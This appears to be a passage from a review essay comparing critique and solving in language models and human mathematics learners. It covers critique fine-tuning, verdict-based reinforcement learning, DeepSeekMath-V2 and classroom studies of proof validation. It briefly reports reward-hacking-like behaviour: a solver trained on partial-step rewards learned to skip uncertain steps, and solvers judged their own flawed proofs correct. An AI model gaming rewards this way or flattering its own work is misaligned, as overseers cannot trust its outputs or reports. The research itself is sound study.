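*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) measures this more directly. After training on critiques by DeepSeek-R1, a model raised its accuracy on a 30-problem competition from 23.3% to 40.0% with one round of correction. After training on its own critiques, it went from 23.3% to 33.3%. The two final scores differ by only two problems, and correcting an answer takes more than the ability to critique it. The paper also found that training on Wang and colleagues' critiques lowered the performance of a model that already wrote long chains of thought, perhaps because the critiques are short and taught it to write less.

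### Six hundred critiques of one problem

In June 2025, much of the same group tried the method with a single problem (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025, *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*). The problem was about how wind pressure on a sail depends on the sail's area and the wind's speed. Ten models wrote ten solutions each, seven stronger models critiqued all 100, and the researchers kept 600 critiques. As a baseline, they trained on 600 correct solutions to the same problem, written by the same seven stronger models. The table shows average solving accuracy on six benchmarks, in percent.

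| Model | No further training | 600 solutions | 600 critiques | Reinforcement learning on one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1 | 18.5 | 32.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.5 | 15.4 | 21.7 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 22.9 | 42.2 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 36.0 | – |

Training on one problem about wind pressure brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 76.4% on MATH, close to the 80.2% it reached after training on 50,000 critiques of varied problems. One problem can't have taught the model much new mathematics, so most of the improvement seems to come from bringing out ability it already had.

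Some of the gain may come from how researchers measure the untrained model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 55.4% on MATH before training in the first study and 58.6% in the second, while other researchers, evaluating it more carefully, got 64.3%. With their baseline scores, the average gain from the 600 critiques shrinks from 15 points to 10. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which random or incorrect rewards raised the scores of Qwen2.5-Math models but not those of other families. This fits the table, where Llama gained only about 4 points.

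Results on logic tasks support the same conclusion. On a task that asks what ambiguous pronouns refer to, training on critiques of one time-arithmetic problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.3%. Training on critiques of a problem from the pronoun task itself raised it to only about 24%. Time arithmetic is unrelated to pronouns, so the model probably learned something general, such as how to work through a question and state an answer.

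The critique training text also included solutions, because the teachers were prompted to give the correct solution whenever they found an error. The 600 critiques covered 100 different attempts, whereas the 600 solutions must have been fairly repetitive. This variety accounts for some of the advantage, since the average score dropped from 42.2% to about 38% when all the attempts came from one model.

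Even the sample critique in the paper is wrong. The solution gives the cube root of 2,048 as 12, when it is about 12.7. To check this, the teacher calculates 1,728 × 4 / 256 as 32, when it is 27, and concludes that the work is "completely correct".

Wang and colleagues report mixed results from critique fine-tuning on models that were already strong at reasoning. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used critique fine-tuning on 4,000 problems as a baseline. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on eight benchmarks from 32.0% to 34.8%, compared with 33.0% for training on solutions. For Qwen3-8B, a reasoning-trained model, it raised the average from 53.2% to 54.2%, while training on solutions gave 56.3%.

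### Rewarding verdicts instead of answers

Reinforcement learning allows a cleaner comparison because no teacher writes any text. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 in two ways, using the same algorithm and problems for both. In one, the model earned a reward for each problem it solved correctly, and in the other, for each correct verdict on its own solutions.

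The algorithm samples eight responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight responses get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the two each have an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six about −0.6. When all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

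For the verdict training, Chen and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and left out problems the model had failed on every attempt. After 1,000 steps of either kind of training, they measured solving on six mathematics benchmarks and critique on solutions written by a different model. The table gives accuracies in percent and lengths in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

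| Measure | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving, after training on answers | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Solving, after training on verdicts | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Critique, untrained | 45.6 | 59.8 | 64.5 |
| Critique, after training on answers | 46.0 | 55.2 | 68.8 |
| Critique, after training on verdicts | 62.3 | 65.7 | 69.5 |
| Solution length, after training on answers | 1,604 | 3,273 | 4,458 |
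| Solution length, after training on verdicts | 1,227 | 1,936 | 1,152 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve doesn't improve critique, while learning to critique improves solving about as much as training on solving does. The first claim holds for the two smaller models, whose critique accuracy changed by +0.4 and −4.6 points after training on answers. But the largest, the 7B model, gained 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 it gained from training on verdicts.

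With only three models, we can't tell whether transfer from solving to critique grows with model size or the differences are due to chance variation between training runs. The critique scores are also raw accuracies, so they could change because a model became stricter or more lenient.

The second half of the conclusion depends on how well the models solved problems before training, which Chen and colleagues report only for the smallest model, using a majority vote over many attempts. On four of the benchmarks, this 1.5B model averaged 23.1% before training, 23.4% after training on answers and 25.1% after training on verdicts. Training on verdicts therefore did better than training on answers, but training on answers had barely improved the model.

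The paper reports no solving scores for the 3B and 7B models before training, so similar scores after the two kinds of training could mean that both helped or that neither did. Training on answers may have gone badly in places. The 7B model scored 70.9% on MATH after training on answers and 74.7% after training on verdicts, even though MATH was easier than the other benchmarks and training on answers had included 1,000 steps of practice at exactly this kind of task. But training on answers was better by about 6 points on two sets of competition problems, so the half-point difference between the averages hides larger differences in both directions.

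*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* also found a small transfer from solving to critique. Training Qwen3-8B on answers until it stopped improving made it only slightly more useful as a critic of its own work. Rewarding correct verdicts didn't help much either. The experiment measured whether critiques led to better second attempts, and a critic can learn to recognize wrong answers without learning to explain what to fix.

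### Training one model on both

If the two kinds of training teach different things, a model should benefit from both. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of combining them. The table shows average solving accuracy in percent.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Verdicts first, then answers | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
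| Alternating periods | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Alternating the two kinds of training worked best at every size, though at 3B it only tied with training on verdicts alone (29.5%). Mixing both in every step made the 7B model worse than training on answers only. Timing evidently matters, though the differences are small enough that repeat runs might change the ranking. Combining the two also hurt in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, where adding 50,000 good solutions to the critiques lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from 57.1% to 54.8%, and training on the solutions after the critiques lowered it to 51.6%.

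*JudgeRLVR* (2026) reports better results from training a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to judge solutions before training it to write them. The model improved at mathematics, and its solutions became about 42% shorter.

The largest project of this kind deals with proofs, which often have no final answer to reward. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and trained a critic to predict the scores. A critic can correctly predict a low score while inventing the flaw, so they trained a second critic to check whether the reported flaws were real. When the second critic's ratings were added to the first critic's reward, the average quality of the critiques, as rated by the second critic, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted proof scores remained as accurate as before.

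They then used the trained critic's weights as the starting point for the solver. The solver had to write a proof and a critique of it, and its reward was:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-critique

If the proof is fatally flawed, the solver earns 0.24 for describing the flaw accurately and nothing for claiming that the proof is perfect. It earns 1 for a sound proof with an accurate self-critique, so it does best by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes.

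DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. This took a great deal of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 critiques of each proof. The results show that one model can become very good at both solving and critiquing, but not how much each kind of training contributed to the other, because Shao and colleagues did not train a comparable solver from other starting weights.

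They also report two failures to transfer. Models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws. And before training rewarded honest self-critique, a solver that wrote a proof and judged it in the same response tended to call it correct, even when the separate critic easily found errors. So learning to write better proofs didn't teach the solver to judge them strictly.

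### When a critic improves a separate solver

A solver can also benefit from critiques without learning to write any. Experiments that test this give less evidence about whether solving and critiquing share a basis, and more about which information in a critique is useful.

In Zhang and colleagues' method, Critique-GRPO, the solver attempts a problem several times. If every attempt fails, a critic comments on the attempts and the solver revises them. The solver then trains on the first attempts and some of the revisions, favouring correct ones. Its reward depends only on its answers. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.1% with Critique-GRPO, compared with 42.7% with the best ordinary reinforcement learning, and Qwen3-8B averaged 68.3%, compared with 64.5%.

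They first tested whether critiques could help a trained Qwen2.5-7B with problems it had failed in all four attempts. When the researchers told the model only that its solution was incorrect, it revised the solution correctly on 7.1% of these problems. Adding the correct final answer made no difference (6.9%). With a step-by-step critique from another model, it succeeded on 55.4%, so the improvement evidently came from information about the steps. Some of that information may have been the solution itself, since a detailed critique can contain much of it.

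Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit as a reduction in search. Suppose a solution has *L* steps with *S* options at each. If the solver learns only whether the final answer is right, it may have to try up to *S*^*L* combinations. If a critic always identifies the first wrong step, the solver can fix the steps one at a time and needs at most about *S* × *L* attempts. With ten options and five steps, that is 50 attempts instead of 100,000. The argument depends on the critic locating errors reliably, which many critics don't do. In this test, only about 60% of the critiques were valid.

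The training results are less dramatic than this argument suggests. Telling the solver only that its attempts were wrong achieved about 40% of the total gain for both models. When the other parts of the method were added one by one for Qwen2.5-7B, step-by-step critiques with a randomly chosen revision added 0.6 points, and choosing better revisions added 0.7. The largest gain, 3.1 points, came from giving more weight to revisions that the solver was unlikely to write on its own. Producing those revisions required critiques, but much of the benefit came from how the training used the revisions.

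The critic also didn't have to be stronger than the solver. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% when it critiqued its own attempts, almost the same as with the outside critic, so in that case the solver can't have been learning mathematics from a stronger model.

*Self-Trained Verification* reports a similar result. The researchers took a solver that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve and trained it to revise its solutions after reading a trained critic's comments, again rewarding only the final answer. The solver's first attempts also improved when tested without the critic. Accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on one set of hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on a harder set. The same amount of additional ordinary training produced no improvement.

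Most of this gain didn't depend on the trained critic. Averaged over both sets, first-attempt accuracy was 23.7% before training, 31.2% after training with the critic, and 29.8% after training with the solver's own comments. So practice at revising may matter more here than the quality of the critique. The trained critic made more difference when the solver could revise its work during the test, with a lead of about 4 points after 20 rounds.

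In *FAPO*, the critic affects only the reward. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on final answers, about 30% of its right answers had flawed reasoning, and this share hardly changed as its accuracy rose. *FAPO* therefore trained a critic to find such solutions. The solver then received a reward of 1 for a sound solution, 0 for a right answer with flawed reasoning and −1 for a wrong answer.

The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, so the effect of a 0 reward for flawed solutions with right answers changes over time. Early on, most attempts are wrong and the average is below 0, so training encourages these solutions. Once sound solutions outnumber wrong ones, the average is above 0 and training discourages the flawed solutions with right answers.

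With this reward, a 32-billion-parameter solver's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from 38.9% to 42.4%. The share of its right answers with flawed reasoning, as judged by another model, fell from 15.5% to 7.1%. People who checked 20 right answers from each solver found flawed reasoning in 4 without the critic and 2 with it. This is consistent with the model's judgments, but the sample is too small to be sure.

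The critic had 4 billion parameters and was trained on labels from Qwen3-32B. It earned more reward the closer the step it picked was to the labelled one. Its F1 for detecting flawed solutions with right answers rose from 81.2 to 89.4, slightly above Qwen3-32B's 87.8, mostly because it stopped flagging trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions. Solvers trained with the improved critic did better than those trained with the original.

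A critic used this way can also reinforce bad habits in the solver. In one variant, the reward was the share of steps before the first error. The solver learned to write only the steps it was sure of and skip the rest, and it stopped improving.

### What might carry over

One proposed explanation is that critique training shows a model right and wrong steps side by side and explains what to avoid, whereas training on solutions shows only what to write. Wang and colleagues favour this explanation and compare it with how people learn. Their single-problem experiment gives it some support. Of the four problems they tried, critiques of the sail problem gave the best result (42.2%), and about half of a test model's attempts at that problem were right. Two easier problems gave 37.9% and 38.7%, and a much harder one gave 36.3%. But four problems are too few to separate the effect of contrast from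 other differences between the problems. A direct test would train one model on critiques of right solutions only and another on critiques of an even mix of right and wrong ones.

Another possibility is that training on verdicts is partly training on solving in disguise. To earn a reward for a verdict, a model can solve the problem and compare answers. Suppose it always does this, and judges the same candidate solution eight times:

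- If the candidate is right, only the judgements in which the model finds the right answer earn a reward. This is exactly the reward it would get for solving.
- If the candidate is wrong, nearly every judgement earns a reward, because the model's own answer will differ from the candidate's whether or not it is right. The advantages are then close to zero and the model learns little.

With equal numbers of right and wrong candidates, about half of the training on verdicts would then be ordinary training on solving. The labels carry the same information in both cases because they come from the same reference answers. Such training could produce the transfer that Chen and colleagues found even if the model learned nothing about examining steps. It would also explain why training on answers improved the 7B model's verdicts, if larger models are more likely to check by solving again. One test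 would be to read what the model writes while judging and count how often it works out its own answer. Another would be to give the trained critics VAIR's solutions, which have right answers but invalid reasoning.

Chen and colleagues suggest instead that a model trained on verdicts learns when checking is worthwhile, so it spends less text on checks that change nothing. They point to its shorter solutions, which at 7B parameters were about a quarter as long as those of the model trained on answers. *JudgeRLVR* reports that after its model had learned to judge, words such as "wait" and "however" became much rarer as it trained on solving.

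But shorter solutions aren't evidence of better checking. Training on answers often makes solutions longer, because longer chains of thought tend to reach more right answers. Training on verdicts doesn't favor longer solutions in this way, so they may have stayed short. Chen and colleagues' table doesn't include solution lengths before training, so it doesn't show whether one model's solutions shrank or the other's grew.

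The better evidence comes from an experiment in which GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into the beginnings of solutions to 1,545 problems, and the models had to continue from there. The model trained on verdicts reached the right answer clearly more often than the untrained one, while training on answers helped only a little. This suggests that training on verdicts improved recovery from errors partway through a solution, which is closer to critique than solving from scratch is. Some models may have started over, though, so it would help to know how often the continuations identified the planted mistake.

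## Solving and finding errors in human mathematics learners

Wang and colleagues compared critique training with the way people learn. Some education researchers have tested whether students who know some mathematics can spot flaws in other people's work, and others have tested whether finding flaws makes students better at solving problems. Both sets of results depend heavily on what the students already know. As in research on models, few of these studies measured solving and critique on the same problems.

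### Four attempts at one theorem

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight undergraduates who were a few weeks into their first course on writing proofs. The students first tried to prove that *n* is divisible by 3 whenever *n*² is, and two succeeded. The students then read four short arguments by earlier students and said whether each was a proof. Selden and Selden judged that only one was.

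The theorem is true, so the flawed arguments, like VAIR's solutions, reach a right conclusion through invalid reasoning. One starts from *n* = 3*m*, which it has to prove, and calculates that *n*² = 3(3*m*²). The algebra is correct, but it proves the converse, that if *n* is divisible by 3, so is *n*². On first reading, four of the eight students accepted this argument, two rejected it and two were unsure.

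Across all four arguments, 46% of the students' first judgements were correct, which Selden and Selden say is about what chance would give. By the end of the interview, 81% were correct. Both figures need some care. The students could answer "unsure" at first, and did so 28% of the time, but they had to commit themselves at the end. Of the first judgements in which they did commit themselves, 65% were correct. And because three of the four arguments count as flawed, a student who rejected everything would have scored 75%. Separating the sound argument from the flawed ones gives a clearer result:

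| | First reading | End of interview |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument accepted | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Flawed arguments rejected | 10 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Flawed arguments accepted | 8 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Unsure about a flawed argument | 6 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The false acceptance rate fell only from 33% to 25%, so most of the students' improvement came from correctly rejecting arguments they had been unsure about. The interviewer, who was their own teacher, also helped by answering questions about how people write proofs and prompting them to look again, but didn't reveal which arguments were sound. One student first called the argument for the converse a proof, then rejected it after several questions and half a minute of silence.

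The two students who had proved the theorem were the only ones to point out that this argument proves the converse. This suggests that solving a problem helps with critiquing solutions to it, but this is only two students, and they may just have been better at mathematics. Working on the proof also misled one of them, who had made a false start on her own proof and then wrongly saw the same misstep in another of the arguments.

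If this group had a gap between solving and critiquing, the students were better at critiquing, since only a quarter of them could prove the theorem. But they could have judged some proofs correctly by guessing, which they couldn't do when writing a proof.

### Students compared with mathematicians

For *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock showed the same four arguments and two others to 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians. The students had good school grades and had taken two semesters of proof-based calculus and linear algebra. The table shows how many people in each group accepted each argument.

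| Argument | Students (of 18) | Mathematicians (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claims that 3*n*(*n* + 2) + 1 is divisible by 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 2. Proof by contradiction, which Selden and Selden consider sound | 11 | 7 |
| 3. Goes from *n* × *n* = 3*x* to "3 divides *n*" without a reason | 4 | 5 |
| 4. Proves the converse | 11 | 0 |
| 5. Finds the integral of 1/*x* by taking a limit | 11 | 6 |
| 6. Uses a false claim about prime factors | 8 | 0 |

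Arguments 1, 4 and 6 contain clear mistakes. The mathematicians never accepted them, but the students accepted them 28 times out of 54 (52%). The students accepted argument 2, which is sound, only slightly more often (61%), so as a group they could barely tell sound reasoning from unsound.

Some of the mistakes take little knowledge to find. Argument 6 is an attempted proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It relies on the claim that any number with this remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. But 21 is a counterexample, because its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave a remainder of 3.

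In a 2010 study by Keith Weber, reported by Inglis and Alcock, few successful undergraduates accepted examples as proof, but many accepted invalid deductive arguments. These students seem to understand what a proof is without being able to judge reliably whether an argument is one.

Inglis and Alcock also tracked where people looked. The two groups spent about the same time overall, but the students spent 55% of theirs on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians moved their eyes back and forth between consecutive lines more often than the students did. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were working out the unstated reason why one line follows from another. This is plausible, though eye movements show only where people look, not what they conclude.

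A student who correctly rejects a proof may not have found the mistake. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) describes a study he did with Alcock in which 13 mathematics students read a flawed proof in real analysis. Six rejected it, but only two had a valid reason, so counting rejections would have overstated threefold how many students found the flaw.

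### How mathematicians check a proof

Weber asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while they judged up to eight arguments, including Selden and Selden's four. Seven first worked out what kind of proof they were reading and what it assumed, then checked it line by line. One mathematician rejected the argument for the converse as soon as he saw that it assumed its conclusion, without needing a proof of his own to compare it with.

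Several of these mathematicians said that they first skim a proof to get the overall picture, but Inglis and Alcock's eye-tracking doesn't support this. On average, the mathematicians they tracked had spent half of their reading time before they first looked at the last line. Inglis and Alcock suggest that Weber's mathematicians may have been describing how they read to understand a proof, not how they check one. But Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences in eye movements between the two kinds of reading. Another possibility is that mathematicians can often recognize the structure of a short proof from its first few lines.

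The line-by-line checks were often informal. The mathematicians accepted without comment 122 of the 225 statements that they could reasonably have questioned. In another 77 cases they hesitated and then found a justification. They gave what amounted to a small proof in 15 of these cases, an informal reason in 33 and only examples in 19, and the other ten justifications fitted no category. One mathematician accepted a general claim about powers of 3 after checking that 3² + 1 = 10. Weber notes that someone who does this may already have been fairly sure of the claim.

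So expert critics leave many steps unproved and supply steps that the writer left out. This makes it hard to say when a missing step is an error. All eight of Weber's mathematicians knew that a prime dividing a product must divide one of its factors, which would justify argument 3. Five still rejected the argument, with reservations. Weber interprets this to mean that they didn't know whether the student's course had established this fact, and so whether the student could use it without stating it.

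Critics can therefore disagree about a gap without either having made a mistake. *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) found a strong consensus that typical proofs by standard methods were valid, but no such consensus on more controversial methods, such as drawing conclusions from a picture. In Inglis and Alcock's study, 14 of 18 students rejected argument 3, compared with 7 of 12 mathematicians. This probably doesn't mean that the students were better critics. With groups this small the difference may be chance, or the students may have distrusted an argument with so little algebra.

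### Finding errors in one's own work

Solvers also have to find their own errors without being told that there are any. In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, Allwood and Montgomery (1982) had ten people think aloud while solving two statistics problems and instructed ten to check each substep in various ways. The solvers noticed 25 of their 56 errors (45%) while solving, and about half of the 25 were calculation errors. The checking instructions eliminated nine errors.

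Among those who thought aloud, the most common reason for noticing an error was that a calculation produced an extreme value. Checking for extreme values takes little effort and doesn't require solving the problem again. It would work on the pen problem if Ana seemed to get $26 in change from a $20 note, but it wouldn't catch the wrong answer of $2, which is an ordinary amount. It also can't catch a bad method that gives a believable number.

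We can't compare the 45% directly with the students' success at judging proofs. The solvers had to find errors in their own calculations while still working on the problem, whereas the students reading proofs knew they had to judge them. Solvers' errors also include misunderstandings, which can make the errors look right on a second reading. To separate these effects, researchers would have to show the same errors to the people who made them and to others of similar ability.

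### Does finding errors teach solving?

An *erroneous example* is a worked solution containing a mistake that a learner has to find, explain or correct. Teachers can use one in place of a problem to solve or alongside a correct example. How we should interpret an experiment on erroneous examples depends on what it compares them with.

*Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system* (Adams, McLaren and colleagues, 2014) assigned 208 middle-school students either to find, explain and correct a fictional student's errors with decimals, or to solve equivalent problems with feedback. The critique group did better on a delayed test and was better at judging whether answers were correct, although the solving group liked its lessons more. McLaren, Adams and Mayer repeated the experiment with 390 students in 2015, and the critique group again did better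 on the delayed test but not on the test straight after the lessons.

Two experiments found the same delayed gain, which is fairly good evidence that critiquing can teach solving. But the critique group also practised solving, because correcting an error means working out the right solution. The experiments therefore show that the whole activity was useful, but not whether finding errors helped on its own.

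The advantage over solving also doesn't always appear. In *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues found no learning benefit from adding erroneous examples for undergraduates using an online fraction tutor. One possible explanation is that undergraduates have usually studied fractions many times before, so they may have had less to gain than children learning decimals.

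Studying correct examples can also teach more than solving problems, so researchers have to compare erroneous examples with correct ones to find out whether the errors themselves help. The evidence from these comparisons is less consistent. Durkin (2009), in *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples*, had 74 fourth- and fifth-grade students learn about the size of decimals. Some compared a correct example with an incorrect one, and others compared two correct ones. Those who saw errors learned correct procedures better, remembered more of the key concepts, and talked more about correct concepts while explaining the examples. Durkin and Rittle-Johnson published what appears to be the same study in 2012.

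*The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude* (Durkin, 2012) did not reproduce this benefit in a larger experiment, in which 342 students of the same age worked in pairs for about two hours. One group compared incorrect and correct examples side by side, another studied them one after the other, and a third studied only correct examples. Overall, the groups did not differ in their knowledge of concepts or procedures, or in how often they made errors typical of a misconception. After the lessons, about 36% of the students were still highly confident when they made errors. The second experiment should count for more than the first because it had more than four times as many students and came from the same researcher.

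Experiments in algebra have been more favourable. In *Using example problems to improve student learning in algebra*, Booth, Lange and colleagues (2013) added examples to a computer tutor's unit on two-step equations and prompted students to explain why each solution was right or wrong. In the second of their two experiments, incorrect examples seemed especially good for understanding concepts, whether alone or mixed with correct ones, but each group had only about 20 students. Acosta-Tello also reports that a mixture of correct and incorrect examples improved conceptual understanding of equations more than two correct examples did, and that their order made no significant difference.

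But *Can Feedback, Correct, and Incorrect Worked Examples Improve Numerical Magnitude Estimation Precision?* found that correct examples helped people place numbers on a line more precisely, and incorrect ones did not. Barbieri and Silla, in *Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures*, review a 2020 algebra experiment in which incorrect examples beat problem solving but only matched correct examples on knowledge of an equation's features. We would expect this algebra result if much of the benefit came from studying a worked solution, whether correct or incorrect.

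A 2023 meta-analysis by Barbieri and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Across 55 studies, worked examples in mathematics had a medium benefit overall (*g* = 0.48, or about half a standard deviation). Studies that used only correct examples found larger benefits than those that included incorrect ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns both kinds of example, because the studies also differed in other ways. *Targeting fraction misconceptions and reducing high confidence errors in an online tutor* (2024) calls past results on incorrect examples inconclusive, which seems right.

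### Who benefits from seeing errors

Some of the inconsistency may come from differences in what learners already know. In 2007, Große and Renkl taught people probability using either correct solutions only or a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. The mixture helped learners with good prior knowledge solve new kinds of problems, but those with poor prior knowledge did better with correct solutions only, possibly because incorrect solutions confuse learners who don't know enough to see why a step is wrong.

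Durkin's larger experiment only partly fits this account. Prior knowledge mattered, but it affected which of two ways of showing errors worked better. Students who rarely showed misconceptions at the start learned procedures better when they studied incorrect and correct examples one after the other than when they compared them side by side. For students with frequent misconceptions, none of the three methods was better than the others.

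Who makes the error may also matter. In 2023, Wong found that learners who deliberately made errors and then corrected them were better at applying what they had learned to distant subjects than learners who spotted and corrected the same kind of deliberate errors by their peers. The learners didn't expect this benefit or recognize it even after the test. The work was not specifically about mathematics, but it is a reason to doubt that people learn from errors simply by reading other people's mistakes.

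### Are people better critics of others than of themselves?

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people should be better at judging arguments than at producing them. According to their *argumentative theory*, which they set out at length in 2011, human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and evaluating what others say. A speaker can start with a weak argument and improve it if a listener objects, but a listener who accepts weak arguments risks being misled. The theory therefore predicts that people are careless and biased when they argue for their own views, but demanding when they judge other people's arguments.

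Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants answered short logic problems and gave an argument for each answer. In one problem, a shop sells apples, and none of its apples are organic. It follows that some of the shop's fruits are not organic, but not that none are. Participants then judged other people's arguments for different answers and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers secretly presented a different answer as the participant's own and the participant's real argument as somebody else's.

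Of the people who didn't notice the swap, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected an argument they had made themselves a few minutes earlier. Rejection was more common when the argument supported an invalid answer than when it supported a valid one, so people weren't just objecting to everything.

The swap led participants to believe both that the argument was someone else's and that they had given a different answer, so some may have rejected the argument out of loyalty to that answer. The percentages also leave out participants who recognized their own argument, and these may be the ones who had thought about it most carefully. A cleaner experiment would present people's arguments as someone else's without attributing any answer to the participants.

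Mercier and Sperber expect people to be most demanding when they disagree with a conclusion. The undergraduates who accepted half of the clearly flawed proofs were judging other people's arguments, but the theorems were true, so the results don't necessarily conflict with the theory. The students also needed more mathematics to find the flaws than anyone needs for the apples problem, and being suspicious of an argument doesn't help much if one can't follow it. A useful test would give students equally flawed arguments for plausible but false theorems and see whether they reject more of them.

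*An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, by Sun and colleagues, echoes the title of Mercier and Sperber's book *The Enigma of Reason*, and the adults in its VAIR experiment did critique nearly as well as they solved. Most models in *Self-Correction Bench* corrected someone else's errors better than their own, somewhat like Trouche and colleagues' participants. Mercier and Sperber's theory can't explain this in models, because it depends on how reasoning evolved among people who argue with each other. A model's training may produce a similar pattern for different reasons.

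### Which comparisons with models are fair?

The fairest comparison would have people and models solve the same problems and judge the same solutions, using the same instructions and marking scheme. VAIR comes closest, though its participants saw only the easier items. None of the proof studies meets this standard, so the students' 52% false acceptance rate can't be compared with a model's rate on ProcessBench to decide which is the better critic. The choice of people matters as much as the choice of model. On Inglis and Alcock's three clearly flawed arguments, "human performance" could mean accepting half of them or none, depending on who is tested.

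Prior knowledge is the hardest difference to remove. The undergraduates were new to proofs, while a model's training text probably includes the theorem about *n*² and 3 many times, along with correct proofs of it. The arguments were published in 2003 and researchers have reused them, so the training text may also include an analysis of their flaws. A fair test would need new arguments with the same kinds of flaw, preferably for theorems that are new to both the students and the model.

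Motivation and effort differ too. Inglis and Alcock paid each participant £8, and Selden and Selden's students sat opposite their own teacher, who encouraged them to keep thinking. A model doesn't get bored or want to please a teacher, but its score can change greatly with how much reasoning researchers allow. Prompting a model to check again is only loosely comparable to the teacher's questions, which responded to what each student had just said. Selden and Selden's students could also say at first that they were unsure, whereas most tests force a model to choose. Giving models and students the same option would show whether a false acceptance came from confidence or from a guess.

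The training experiments are even harder to compare. In both Adams and colleagues' study and *Critique Fine-Tuning*, learners who worked on critiques became better solvers than those who worked on solutions. But the students received a few lessons and found and corrected errors themselves, while the models learned to reproduce GPT-4o's critiques. Adams and colleagues also showed that their students became better at judging answers, which Wang and colleagues did not test directly in their models. Another difference is that the students' advantage appeared only on the later test, after they had had time to forget, while a model's weights don't change between the end of training and the test.
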